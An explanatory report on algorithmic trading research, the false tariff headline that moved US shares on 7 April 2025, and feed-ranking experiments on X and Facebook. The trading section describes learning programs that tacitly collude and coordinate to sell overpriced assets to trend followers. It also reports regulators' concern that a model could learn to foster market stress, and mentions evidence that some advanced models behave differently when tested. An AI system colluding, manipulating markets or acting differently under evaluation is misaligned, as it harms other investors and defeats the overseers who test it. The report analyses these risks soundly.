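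Consistent with this, Chen, Goldstein and Jiang (2007) found in *Price Informativeness and Investment Sensitivity to Stock Price* that companies' investment followed their share prices more closely when the prices seemed to contain more private information, such as the analyst's count. But this pattern makes it hard to prove that companies learn from prices, because prices and investment can also respond separately to the same news.

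Algorithms could weaken this process by making research less profitable. Say the analyst spends $50,000 on research and wants to sell 100,000 shares before they fall by $1. If she can sell them all at today's price, she gains $100,000. But if fast traders notice the pattern in her orders and sell ahead of her, she might get 60 cents less per share on average. Her gain would then be $40,000, which is less than the research cost. Prices could then reflect public news faster but contain less unpublished information.

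Weller (2018), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Reduce Information Acquisition?*, measured how much of the price change around an earnings announcement had already occurred in the month before it, using 54,879 observations, each covering one stock in one quarter. If most of the change comes only with the announcement, investors had found out little in advance. For each standard deviation of extra algorithmic trading, prices contained 9% to 13% less information ahead of the announcement. Algorithmic traders might prefer companies about which there is less to discover, so Weller used the fact that a one-cent tick is a much larger fraction of a $10 share than of a $100 share, which affects how much algorithms trade it. This is stronger evidence than a plain correlation, but companies with low and high share prices may differ in other ways.

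Because the SEC picked companies at random, its tick size experiment gives cleaner evidence. Lee and Watts (2021), in *Tick Size Tolls*, found that at companies with the five-cent tick, algorithmic trading fell, people looked up official filings more often, and share prices better predicted the next earnings figures. Ye, Zheng and Zhu (2023), in *The Effect of Tick Size on Managerial Learning from Stock Prices*, found that these companies' investment also became more sensitive to their share prices, as one would expect if managers had more to learn from those prices.

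This is fairly good evidence that the effects spread beyond the stock market, since they reached companies' spending on buildings and equipment. But a larger tick changes more than algorithmic trading, and the companies were all small. Investment that follows the share price more closely also isn't always better, and the experiment lowered some of the same companies' share prices. It is therefore unclear whether slowing down the algorithms would help companies overall.

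### Software that finds its own strategy

Most of this evidence comes from programs that follow rules people wrote. Newer software can find its own strategy by reinforcement learning, trying different actions and repeating the profitable ones. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated a market to see whether such programs would compete or learn not to.

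In each round, a few speculators know what an asset is really worth. Noise traders buy and sell at random, other investors respond only to the price, and a market maker sets that price after seeing the total of the speculators' and noise traders' orders. The more the speculators buy, the more they push up the price they have to pay. Suppose two of them know that an asset is worth £112 when everyone else expects £100, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by £1. Leaving out the noise traders, their choices look like this:

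| Shares bought | Price | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 400 each, the result of competition | £108 | £1,600 each |
| 300 each, the best they can do together | £106 | £1,800 each |
| 450 by one, 300 by the other | £107.50 | £2,025 and £1,350 |

Both speculators gain by holding back, but each is tempted to buy more, as with the ice-cream sellers. If buying too much leads to permanent competition, holding back pays whenever the discount factor δ is at least 0.53. Dou and colleagues set it at 0.95. However, the speculators see only the price, not each other's orders. Noise traders also move the price, so a high price might be due to a rival buying too much or to chance.

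Dou and colleagues then replaced the speculators with programs that use Q-learning, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. Each program keeps a table with an estimated value for every order size in every situation, where a situation consists of the last price, the asset value in the last round and the value in this one. With the settings in the main experiments, that makes 46,500 entries. After each trade the program updates one entry:

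new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit just made + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The programs choose orders at random at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. They cannot communicate and have no information about who else is trading, yet they end up earning more profit than they would under competition. This happens in one of two ways, depending on how much noise there is.

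When there is little noise and enough investors respond only to the price, the programs learn what economists call a price-trigger strategy. At first, large orders look best because the other programs often place small orders by chance. Once all the programs place large orders, their estimates of the profit from such orders fall. Occasional experiments then show that smaller orders earn more after rounds with only a moderate price move. Smaller orders in turn keep price moves moderate, so the programs continue to place them. After a large price move, the programs return to large orders for a while. An economist would call that a punishment, although each program is only repeating what has earned it the most in that situation.

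When there is a lot of noise, the programs earn profits above the competitive level because of a mistake in learning. Suppose a program places a large order to buy and the noise traders happen to buy too. The price shoots up, the program loses heavily, and its estimate of the profit from large orders drops so far that it hardly ever tries them again. A lucky result raises the estimate too far, but the program then repeats the order and soon corrects the error. Because only the underestimates last, all the programs drift towards small orders, and all of them gain from it. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026), a summary of the research, shows that profits were above the competitive level at low and at high noise, but not in between.

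Either way, liquidity falls and prices contain less information. In the example, an asset worth £112 trades at £106 when the speculators hold back and at £108 when they compete. In slides for a 2025 workshop, Dou and colleagues suggest that less informative prices distort decisions in the real economy and leave companies worth less, as in the tick size studies. The simulations cover only the market itself, so these wider effects are an inference.

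Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion requires an agreement or intent. This is mostly a dispute about the word "collusion", since the paper by Dou and colleagues is about tacit collusion. The objection is stronger when the behaviour results from a mistake in learning, where a program could earn more by placing larger orders but never learns to do so. Dou and colleagues accept that an earlier definition of algorithmic collusion might not cover this case.

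People have also kept trading profits high without learning software. Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, studied 100 heavily traded stocks at a time when prices moved in eighths of a dollar. In 70 of them, dealers almost never used the odd eighths, which kept the spread at a quarter of a dollar or more. After newspapers reported this in May 1994, dealers in several large stocks started using odd eighths, and spreads on those stocks fell by nearly half. Investigators later found that some dealers had pressured rivals by phone. The programs in the simulations would leave no such evidence, but the calls fit the common view, which Goldstein describes, that people find it hard to keep colluding without communicating.

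### Programs that plan ahead

*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) describes a second set of simulations, in which the programs also predict how their trades will affect later prices. The market now includes investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, and arbitrageurs who can't trade enough to fully correct a wrong price.

Suppose good news raises an asset's value from £100 to £105. The planning programs buy together and push the price past £105. Trend followers buy because the price is rising, which takes it to £110. The planning programs then sell to them, and the price returns to £105. The trend followers, who paid up to £110, lose money, and much of their loss is the planning programs' profit.

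This is harder to coordinate than trading less. Once the price is far too high, each program would do best to sell before the others. And if one leaves early and no bubble forms, the others have few ways to punish it. The programs still learn to coordinate without communicating, by combining several price triggers. When there is enough trend following, prices swing more.

Human speculators can exploit trend followers too. In 1990, De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann described how rational investors might buy early so they could sell to trend followers later. In the new simulations, several traders coordinate both the buying and the selling. Regulators would normally expect such coordination to require messages between the traders.

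### How far this has reached real markets

Nobody has observed either pattern among learning programs in a real market, and doing so would be hard because, as Goldstein writes, no data are available on which firms use which algorithms. Reinforcement learning already has a limited role in trading. Dou and colleagues point to a Nasdaq order type that the SEC approved in 2023, though its software only adjusts how long an order must wait before it can trade and doesn't choose what to buy. They also write that leading hedge funds are increasingly adopting AI for trading. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in her speech *Agents of change* (2026) that trading firms for now mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. There is no public figure for how much trading such agents do, but Breeden's account suggests that it is small, and she says this could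 change quickly.

Goldstein argues that the simulations are a good guide to real markets because an AI agent, unlike a person in a laboratory, doesn't know that it is in an experiment. That is true of a Q-learning table but less clearly true of the most advanced models, since Breeden mentions evidence that some of them behave differently in tests. The simulated market can also differ from a real one, even if the trader is the same. The main experiments on collusion had only two speculators, and adding more made collusion weaker. The programs also took between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At a thousand rounds a second, that is between five and a half hours and more than eight years of exchange opening time. Firms can avoid the wait by training their software in a simulated market first, but then it isn't obvious that programs from different firms would collude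 when they traded against each other. Goldstein also reports early theoretical work in which human traders often keep an advantage because they have sources of information that the algorithms lack.

Even so, officials have become more worried over the past year. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, had already asked whether trading firms' use of AI could threaten financial stability (*Monsters in the deep?*, 2024). In April 2025 the committee said a model might learn that it profits from market stress and act to make stress more likely, which resembles power-seeking on a small scale. But in October 2025 Hall told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026, the Bank's *Response to TSC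 inquiry report on AI in financial services* described the risks from advanced AI as likely to increase, possibly fast. In November, Hall warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). The committee also assessed the risk of many agents responding to similar information that month (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026).

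Breeden and Adrian also worry mainly about similar reactions. Breeden said in June 2026 that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same triggers, especially if their objectives drift from the original ones. In July, Adrian (2026) wrote in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* that future flash crashes may come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting in parallel to the same information. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026), a survey of research on how markets work, suggests why this could happen. A market can reach a good price even when its traders are naive, provided that their mistakes are independent and cancel out. Agents that learned from the same data or run on the same underlying model may all make the same mistake.

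Neither Breeden nor Adrian cites a market disruption that such agents have caused, and Adrian calls AI's impact so far "evolutionary rather than disruptive". An IMF analysis from October 2024 found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while typical actively managed exchange-traded share funds took more than a year. Fast turnover makes it possible for many funds to sell at once, but it isn't evidence that they would.

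Breeden suggests markets may need something like a kill switch, which would limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is also running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of an agent lead to herding. Adrian is more concerned about fast, automated trading spreading to assets that change hands less often, in private deals or across scattered venues, where circuit breakers and kill switches may not work as well.

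## The false tariff headline of 7 April 2025

On the morning of Monday 7 April 2025, a false report spread on X that President Trump was considering a pause in his new tariffs. American shares gained about $2.4 trillion in ten minutes and lost it again soon afterwards. Prices were already rising before the earliest post anyone has found, although many people concluded that one anonymous post had moved the whole stock market. If they were right, this would be an unusually clear spillover from social media feeds into share trading, two domains where software makes many of the decisions.

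### From a television interview to the trading floor

Trump had announced tariffs on imports from most of the world on 2 April. Over the next two trading days the S&P 500 fell 10.5% and lost about $5 trillion in value, according to Fidelity's *US STOCKS-Dow, S&P 500 end wild session lower*, a Reuters market report. That Sunday, the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman called on X for a 90-day "time out". At about 8:30 on Monday morning (all times are New York time), a Fox News host asked Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, whether Trump would consider one. Hassett answered that the president would decide what he would decide. The remark had no effect on markets at the time, according to The New World's *Was Trump's market carnage the plan all along?*

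Nearly two hours later, a headline in capital letters reported the answer as Hassett saying that Trump was considering a 90-day tariff pause for all countries except China. The timeline below combines CNN's *How Actual 'Fake News' on X Caused Real Market Whiplash Monday Morning* (2025), Czopek's fact-check *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (2025), The Insider's *U.S. stock market soars, then crashes within 30 minutes*, and Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*, which relays reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The sources differ by a few minutes on some events.

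| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9:45 | Shares begin a small recovery |
| 10:01 | The European Commission publishes an offer to drop tariffs on American industrial goods |
| 10:08–10:09 | The rise speeds up |
| 10:11 | Hammer Capital, an anonymous X account with several hundred followers, posts the claim |
| 10:12 | T3 Live, another trading account, posts it; traders cheer on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange |
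| 10:13 | "Walter Bloomberg", an X account with about 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posts it |
| 10:15 | An anchor on the business channel CNBC reads it out; it is in a banner on screen by 10:18 |
| 10:17–10:18 | Prices peak |
| 10:19–10:20 | Reuters reports the claim |
| 10:33 | CNBC reports that the White House calls it "fake news" |
| 10:41 | The S&P 500 has lost $2.5 trillion since its peak |
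| 12:28 | Reuters withdraws its story |

### How far prices rose

Published figures for the rise in the S&P 500 range from 3.4% to more than 8%, mostly because they start from different points. The index was 4.7% below Friday's close early in the session and 3.4% above it at the peak. That is a rise of 8.5% from low to peak, which matches the "over 8%" in half an hour that Axios (2025) reported. *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause* (Roberts, 2025) gives "over 7%", which seems to be a rougher measure of the same rise.

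Neither end of that range covers only the ten minutes from 10:08 to 10:18. The best figure for those minutes is nearly 6%, from the Journal's *How one tweet sent the US stock market on a $2.4 trillion*, which measures the rise from just before the headline. The dollar figures agree. If a 10.5% fall had erased $5 trillion, the companies in the index were worth about $42.6 trillion at Friday's close and $44 trillion at Monday's peak, so a gain of $2.4 trillion to reach that peak is about 5.8%. The index had already recovered 2% or 3% from its low by 10:08. A widely repeated version, quoted by Poynter, overstates both the size and the speed of the rise by saying that shares jumped 8% "in seconds" after CNBC mentioned the claim.

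### Prices moved before the posts

The Walter Bloomberg post, which got most of the blame, can't have started the rise. The account's owner told the Wall Street Journal that he posted the headline partly because the market had already moved so far. He put that move at 4.5% but didn't give a starting point. It can't have been Friday's close, because the index never got that far above it. About a third of the ten-minute rise came before his post if he measured from the morning's low, and nearly four-fifths if he measured from 10:08. He had an obvious interest in saying that others moved the market first, but the cheering at 10:12 supports his account.

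The Hammer Capital post at 10:11 also came a couple of minutes after prices began to climb faster. The account's owner said that trading desks had been sending the headline round since 10:09, and the owner of Walter Bloomberg also claims to have seen it at 10:09, though on X. This would explain the timing, but nobody has produced a message from that minute. Opanasenko's *FT*, a summary of the Financial Times's reporting, says that the newspaper's journalists found no source earlier than 10:11. According to NBC News, Goldman Sachs found no evidence that a screenshot of one of its notes with the headline was authentic. Hammer Capital's owner is also a poor witness, because when NBC first asked, he claimed to have taken the headline from CNBC and Reuters, which both reported it later than he did. He also said publicly that he had traded on the swing.

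The early rise may have had nothing to do with the headline. The European offer had come out a few minutes before, and after a fall of more than 10% many investors were looking for a reason to buy. investingLive described a general sense that day that Trump might delay the tariffs. It is fairly well established that prices moved first, but the reason is still unknown. The posts probably added a good deal to a rise already under way, since most of the publicity came between 10:13 and 10:18 and prices kept climbing until 10:18.

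The fall also began earlier than most accounts suggest, about a quarter of an hour before CNBC aired the White House's denial. By then several people had raised doubts in public. At 10:14 the market news site investingLive, then called ForexLive, told readers to be very careful with the headline because its source was unclear (*A report says Hassett says Trump mulling 90-day pause on tariffs*, 2025). CNBC's David Faber said on air that the channel was still trying to find where it came from. Bloomberg told listeners to its audio feed for traders that unconfirmed posts had pushed the market up (NDTV, *This Is Madness*, 2025). Presumably these doubts stopped the rally, and the denial then helped to erase the remaining gains.

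### When the price becomes the source

The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account couldn't find the headline on any of the main news wires, so he searched X, traced it to T3's account and judged it reliable "given the market movement". Relying on market movement is reasonable on most days, because people who trade with real money often know something, but it only works if the buyers have information of their own.

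Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance that a headline is true, so the odds are 1 to 4. Then shares jump. If such a jump is six times as likely when the headline is true as when it is false, the odds become 6 to 4, a 60% chance. But if the buyers have only read the same headline, shares would have jumped whether it was true or not, so the jump adds no information and the chance is still 20%. A trader who can't tell these two cases apart may buy as if the chance were 60%, which pushes the price up further and makes the headline seem even more likely to be true to the next trader.

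CNBC's journalists also saw shares soaring, looked for the cause, and found the headline. The anchor Carl Quintanilla said, "I think we can go with this headline." While staff were trying to verify it, one employee mistakenly thought someone had confirmed it and put it in the banner. Reuters then published a report that led with the rise in share prices and attributed it to Hassett's supposed remark, as shown by the opening sentence quoted in Mediaite's *CNBC And Reuters Fuel Market Chaos With Inaccurate Reporting*.

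Reuters said publicly that it had drawn on CNBC's headline, but two of its journalists told The Desk that the alert was based on the Walter Bloomberg post and that Reuters held it until CNBC had aired the claim (*Reuters publishes false report on Trump tariffs*, 2025). If they are right, Reuters treated CNBC as a second source when both were relying on the same few posts. The claim was also attributed to more authoritative sources as it spread. One X account with 2,900 reposts said it was citing CNBC, although it had posted before CNBC mentioned the subject, according to investingLive's *The Hassett comment that turned around markets likely didn't happen* (2025). FXStreet's *White House* later described news reports that Hassett himself had told CNBC about the pause.

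It is hard to say how much this loop added to the rise. CNBC read out the headline two or three minutes before the peak, so the broadcast may have contributed to the last part of the rise. The Reuters alert came after the peak, so it can't have contributed to the rise, though it may have slowed the fall or drawn in late buyers.

### How much of the trading was automatic

Some trading firms use software that trades directly on news. A typical program receives a feed of headlines, identifies the company or policy each one concerns, scores it as good or bad news, and checks whether it is new and comes from an approved source. If the score is high enough, the program sends an order within a fraction of a second. Other programs don't process the news but react to the price changes it causes.

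Several reports assume that such software drove the swing. NBC News says that many investors use programs that can search information for buy or sell signals. Wealth Professional writes that the headlines triggered high-frequency trading, and Tani (2025), in *How Bloomberg — and ‘Bloomberg’ — drove markets and headlines*, mentions "some automatic models" that may have mistaken the post for a Bloomberg scoop. None of the three gives a figure or cites trading records. High-frequency firms' overall share of trading can't be used to estimate the software's role, because it covers trades made for every reason and most of these firms respond to orders and prices. Measuring that role would require records of who traded in each second, like those researchers had for the 2010 flash crash.

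The speed of the rise is weak evidence that people, rather than programs, drove it. Programs that trusted the first post would have bought almost at once, but the rise lasted ten minutes, which is slow for machines and about right for people telling each other the news. At the brokerage Siebert in Manhattan, for example, the chief investment officer ran out of his office to find his head trader screaming the news, and didn't believe it. But a slow rise could also come from programs that waited for a larger account to repeat the news, or from ones that bought because the price was rising.

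Software is more likely to have reacted to the false report of explosions at the White House, which hackers posted from the Associated Press's Twitter account on 23 April 2013, than to the 2025 headline. The S&P 500 lost about 1%, or some $136 billion, within about three minutes and recovered within a few more. The post clearly came before the fall, and it came from an organisation that a news-reading program could reasonably be set to treat as reliable. The report was also easier to deny, because anyone at the White House could see that nothing had exploded. The 2025 headline concerned what the president might be considering, and the White House at first seemed as confused as everyone else, according to the Associated Press's *Bogus report on tariff pause briefly lifted markets* (2025).

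Newer programs may be no harder to fool, even though they can read whole articles and search the web for more. *One Fabrication Is Enough*, a paper from November 2026, found that a single invented news article can change the forecasts of systems built on large language models. One example uses a made-up $2.5 billion fine against Disney. However, a trading firm may have other checks before it acts on a forecast.

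### What X's ranking did

X's ranking software may have helped the claim spread, but the evidence is thin. Hammer Capital and Walter Bloomberg both had blue badges, which anyone can buy and which boost an account's posts in other users' feeds. NPR reports that dozens of other accounts with badges reshared the claim. Kate Starbird, who studies disinformation at the University of Washington, told NPR that X's design lets rumours spread extremely fast while corrections lag far behind. X didn't respond to NPR's questions.

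A chronological feed might have spread the Walter Bloomberg post nearly as well as an algorithmic one. The account had some 850,000 followers, many of whom follow it to see headlines quickly. The Insider estimates that the post got 1.2 million views within half an hour, but prices peaked within five minutes of the post, so many of those views came too late to contribute to the rise.

People made the decisions at the steps reporters have reconstructed. The owner of the Walter Bloomberg account on X searched for the headline and copied it, an anchor read it out, and a CNBC employee typed the banner. X's software orders search results, so it may have influenced what the owner found. X also gave traders a free substitute for expensive news services, and its badges made anonymous accounts look more official. Both probably mattered more that morning than how the feed was ranked.

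False news moved markets long before social media and trading algorithms existed. In February 1814, a man dressed as an officer arrived in Dover claiming that Napoleon was dead, and the price of British government debt rose in London until the truth came out later that day. A similar episode on 7 April 2025 took minutes rather than hours because of modern media and trading systems.

### Who could have stopped it, and what it cost

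The market-wide circuit breakers couldn't halt the rise because they respond only to falls. Currency's *The fake tariff rally* mentions this gap when it compares the episode with 2010. Limits on individual shares work in both directions, but they restrict each share's price whether or not the news behind it is true. The swing ended because people asked for a source and nobody had one.

The S&P 500 closed 0.23% lower that day. Someone who put $10,000 into an index fund at the peak had lost about $350 by the close, and whoever sold to them gained. Currencies moved much less than shares, according to investingLive. Shares didn't return to their morning lows immediately after the denial, and some investors became more nervous about betting on further falls because they had just seen how sharply good news could lift prices. The anonymous accounts gained attention and perhaps a quick trading profit,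 but no lasting influence over prices or anything outside the market.

### The real pause two days later

On 9 April Trump did announce a 90-day pause on the higher tariffs on individual countries, but he kept a 10% tariff on most imports and raised the rate on China to 125%. *Understanding Sectoral Responses to Tariff Uncertainty via a High-Dimensional Mediation Analysis* (2026) found that shares in its sample rose by an average of about 8.3% that day, and even the person who had bought at Monday's peak was now in profit.

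The policy looked so much like the false headline that some people suspected a leak, or wondered whether Monday's rally had given Trump the idea. Neither can be ruled out, but Ackman had publicly proposed a 90-day pause before the headline appeared, and Czopek found no credible reports that the administration had publicly considered one by 7 April. PolitiFact reports that Trump explained the decision by saying that several countries were willing to negotiate and that people had been getting "yippy". Hassett said on 10 April that turmoil in the bond market "may have contributed", according to MNI's *TARIFFS*. Neither explanation included the false headline. The rally did show how badly investors wanted a pause, but that would probably have been clear to the White House already from the $5 trillion fall.

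## What experiments on X and Facebook show about feeds and political opinion

How much X's ranking added to the rally after the false tariff headline will probably remain unknown, because nobody can rerun that morning with a different feed. Political opinion is easier to study because researchers can randomly assign each person a feed. If the groups are large, they start out much alike, so a later difference in their opinions is probably due to the feed. Such experiments have found that X's algorithm changed political opinions, but have found no such effect on Facebook or Instagram. Part of the reason may be that researchers studying X could test what happens when people start using an algorithmic feed, while those studying Facebook and Instagram tested only what happens when people stop.

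### X in the summer of 2023

In 2023 X let users choose between two feeds. "Following" showed posts from accounts the user followed, in chronological order. "For you" left out some of those posts, reordered the rest and added posts from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation.

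The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. In July 2023, 6,043 of them completed a first survey, and a random draw gave each person an equal chance of being assigned to the algorithmic feed, which was X's default, or the chronological one. About seven weeks later, 4,965 answered a second survey. Before the experiment, 76% had used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. The draw did not depend on which feed people had used before, so about half of each feed's previous users had to switch.

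Such an experiment can fail if people ignore their assignment or drop out. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to their assigned feed and answering the second survey, and 85% said they had kept to it always or most of the time. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their feed, the figure was 89%. About 22% of those who took the first survey never took the second, but the share was almost identical for the two feeds. Gauthier and colleagues also calculated how much unusual dropouts could have distorted the results, and concluded that dropouts don't explain the results.

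At the end of the experiment, the groups looked like this:

| | Stayed on the chronological feed | Switched the algorithm on | Stayed on the algorithmic feed | Switched the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority given to issues Republicans consider important | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Consider the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Don't have a positive view of Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
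| Follow at least one conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised the priority they gave to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.7 to 8.7). It raised the share who considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable by 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.2), and lowered the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, by 7.4 points (1.8 to 13.0). These estimates are rough because this half of the experiment had only 1,206 people.

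When researchers ask many questions, a few answers will differ between groups by chance, so Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the algorithm on moved the index by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Chance alone would produce a shift that large less than 1% of the time.

The algorithm didn't measurably change which party people identified with or how much warmer they felt towards one party than the other. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* suggests that opinions on current issues can shift quickly, while deeper political identities may take much longer than a few weeks to change. Views also seem to have changed mostly among Republicans and independents, and hardly at all among Democrats, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

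Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on survey answers. This half of the experiment had 3,759 people, about three times as many as the other, so a small sample is not a good explanation. Judging by the published figures, the sample was large enough to detect a fall of about four points on any of the three questions. On the combined index, opinions moved by 0.12 standard deviations when people switched the algorithm on and by 0.02, in the same direction, when they switched it off. A discrepancy that large would be very unlikely if switching off undid the effect of switching on. The evidence is weaker for single questions, and on the question about the Trump investigations the asymmetry could easily be due to chance.

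Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that they had expected some effect on attitudes but not such a one-sided one (*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, 2026). Their explanation for the asymmetry is therefore partly an interpretation made after seeing the results, although they have data to support it.

### How a follow outlasts the algorithm

Part of the explanation is that the algorithm showed people different posts. The browser extension saved the first 100 posts in each participant's two feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues used a language model to classify them. Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. Political activists wrote 27% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 22% in the chronological feed, and news organisations wrote 11%, compared with 27%.

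The tilt towards conservative posts was modest. Their share rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while that of liberal posts rose from 32% to 33%. In every 100 posts, a user would see two or three more conservative posts and about fifteen fewer from news organisations. Losing most of the news could matter as much as the political tilt, but the experiment can't separate their effects because everyone who switched the algorithm on got both changes.

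Some users then follow the accounts they discover. Among participants who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The increase was mostly in follows of conservative activists. The algorithm had boosted liberal activists by about as many percentage points, but people didn't become more likely to follow them. Users' own choices therefore determined part of the result.

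A follow then stays in place until the user removes it. Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts that each post once a day. The algorithm puts posts by three activists in her feed, and she follows all three, who each post ten times a day. If she goes back to the chronological feed, 30 of the 70 new posts each day come from those activists. The algorithm is no longer promoting them, but a chronological feed gives the most space to whoever posts most often.

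Gauthier and colleagues found a real example of this in the chronological feeds that people saw, or would have seen if they had opened them, at the end of the experiment. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who hadn't, and 28% more from conservative activists. There was no such difference before the experiment.

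This can explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect. People who had used the algorithmic feed for a long time had presumably already followed the accounts they liked, so they kept seeing many of the same posts. But the data on follows for people who started on the chronological feed cover only 556 users, so an increase of 3.7 percentage points comes to about ten people. That increase is also smaller than the change in views of Zelensky, so new followers of conservative accounts can't account for all of that change, although people who already followed such accounts may have added more. And everyone who had switched the algorithm on was still supposed to be using it when they took the second survey, so the posts it was showing them may have mattered more than the accounts they had followed.

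An opinion, such as distrust of Zelensky, can also last without the feed reinforcing it. Alternatively, the two groups of users may respond differently. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that personality could still play a part. For example, people who want control over what they see might both choose a chronological feed and react more strongly when they lose that control.

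Nobody switched the algorithm on for a group of people and later switched it off for the same people, which would be the best test of whether its influence persists. The claim that it does comes from combining results from two separate groups, one that had just started using the algorithm and one that had just stopped.

If the effect does persist, changing the software won't be enough to reverse it. After the 2010 flash crash, traders could make money by buying shares that had become too cheap, which helped prices recover within minutes. There is no comparable profit in changing people's opinions back. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Going by the results on X, this option could do more for people who choose it when they join than for people who have used the algorithm for years. Still, seven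 weeks without a reversal doesn't mean the change is permanent. People can unfollow accounts, and they can change their minds for reasons unrelated to X.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, had already run a much larger test of switching off the algorithm, during the 2020 US election. They worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Meta recruited participants through invitations at the top of their feeds, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). For three months, some saw a chronological feed while the others kept the usual one.

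Guess and colleagues hypothesized, among other things, that the chronological feed would make people less polarized. People who used it spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less abusive language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. But the researchers found no significant change in polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

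Related experiments from the same project had similar results. In one, researchers removed most reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds for three months. Participants saw far less political news and knew less about the news afterwards, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change, according to CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook*. In another, researchers cut what people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. According to Reason's *Our News Feeds, Ourselves* (2023), this also reduced the abusive content they saw but didn't change their attitudes.

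These results are consistent with the ones from X, because all of these experiments took something away from people who already used the platform, and doing so on X had no effect on opinions either. The project didn't test whether Facebook's algorithm changed opinions when people first started using it. Many people used Facebook mainly to keep up with friends and family, so the findings from X may not apply to Facebook.

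Leaving a platform also removes posts from accounts people already follow. If those follows sustain the feed's influence, leaving should have more effect than changing the feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such experiments. When researchers paid people to stay off Facebook in 2018, the participants became less politically polarized. In a repeat before the 2020 election, people who left reported somewhat less net voting for Trump, but the difference fell short of the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results fit the explanation, though leaving Facebook also changes how people spend their time and where they get news.

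Another problem with the 2020 experiment is that Meta changed Facebook's algorithm while the experiment was running, as Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024). Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass", or emergency, changes to limit false claims about voter fraud. Using Meta's data on visits to news links, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24%. The comparison group, which kept Facebook's algorithmic feed, therefore saw a feed that was not typical of a normal period.

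Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the chronological feed had 100 such posts, the algorithmic feed had 59. If the emergency changes had already cut the algorithmic feed's number by 24%, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 78, still 22% below the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams measured untrustworthiness differently. The real correction could be larger, since a surge of false claims around the election may have hidden part of the drop. But the drop began around election day, 40 days into a 90-day experiment, which makes the correction smaller.

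The effect on the findings about political attitudes is harder to estimate. A more cautious algorithm could have made the usual feed less polarizing, which would have hidden some of the benefit of switching to a chronological one. This probably doesn't fully explain the null result, because switching X users to a chronological feed didn't change their political attitudes either, and there is no sign that X took similar emergency measures in the summer of 2023.

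Critics also noted that Meta had funded the study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, as University College Dublin reported. Meta had no right to approve the results before publication, and the academics had the final say over the text. But Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, said the researchers hadn't discussed the algorithm change much, although Facebook had announced it publicly, according to Courthouse News. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could temporarily improve its algorithm because it knows researchers are watching. They don't show that Meta did so, and fear of election misinformation is enough to explain the timing of the change.

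The episode does show that Meta could change what people saw without users or regulators having a say. It reduced the reach of untrustworthy news within weeks and later lifted the measures. Some employees said it lifted them to protect growth.

### Moving hostile posts down the feed

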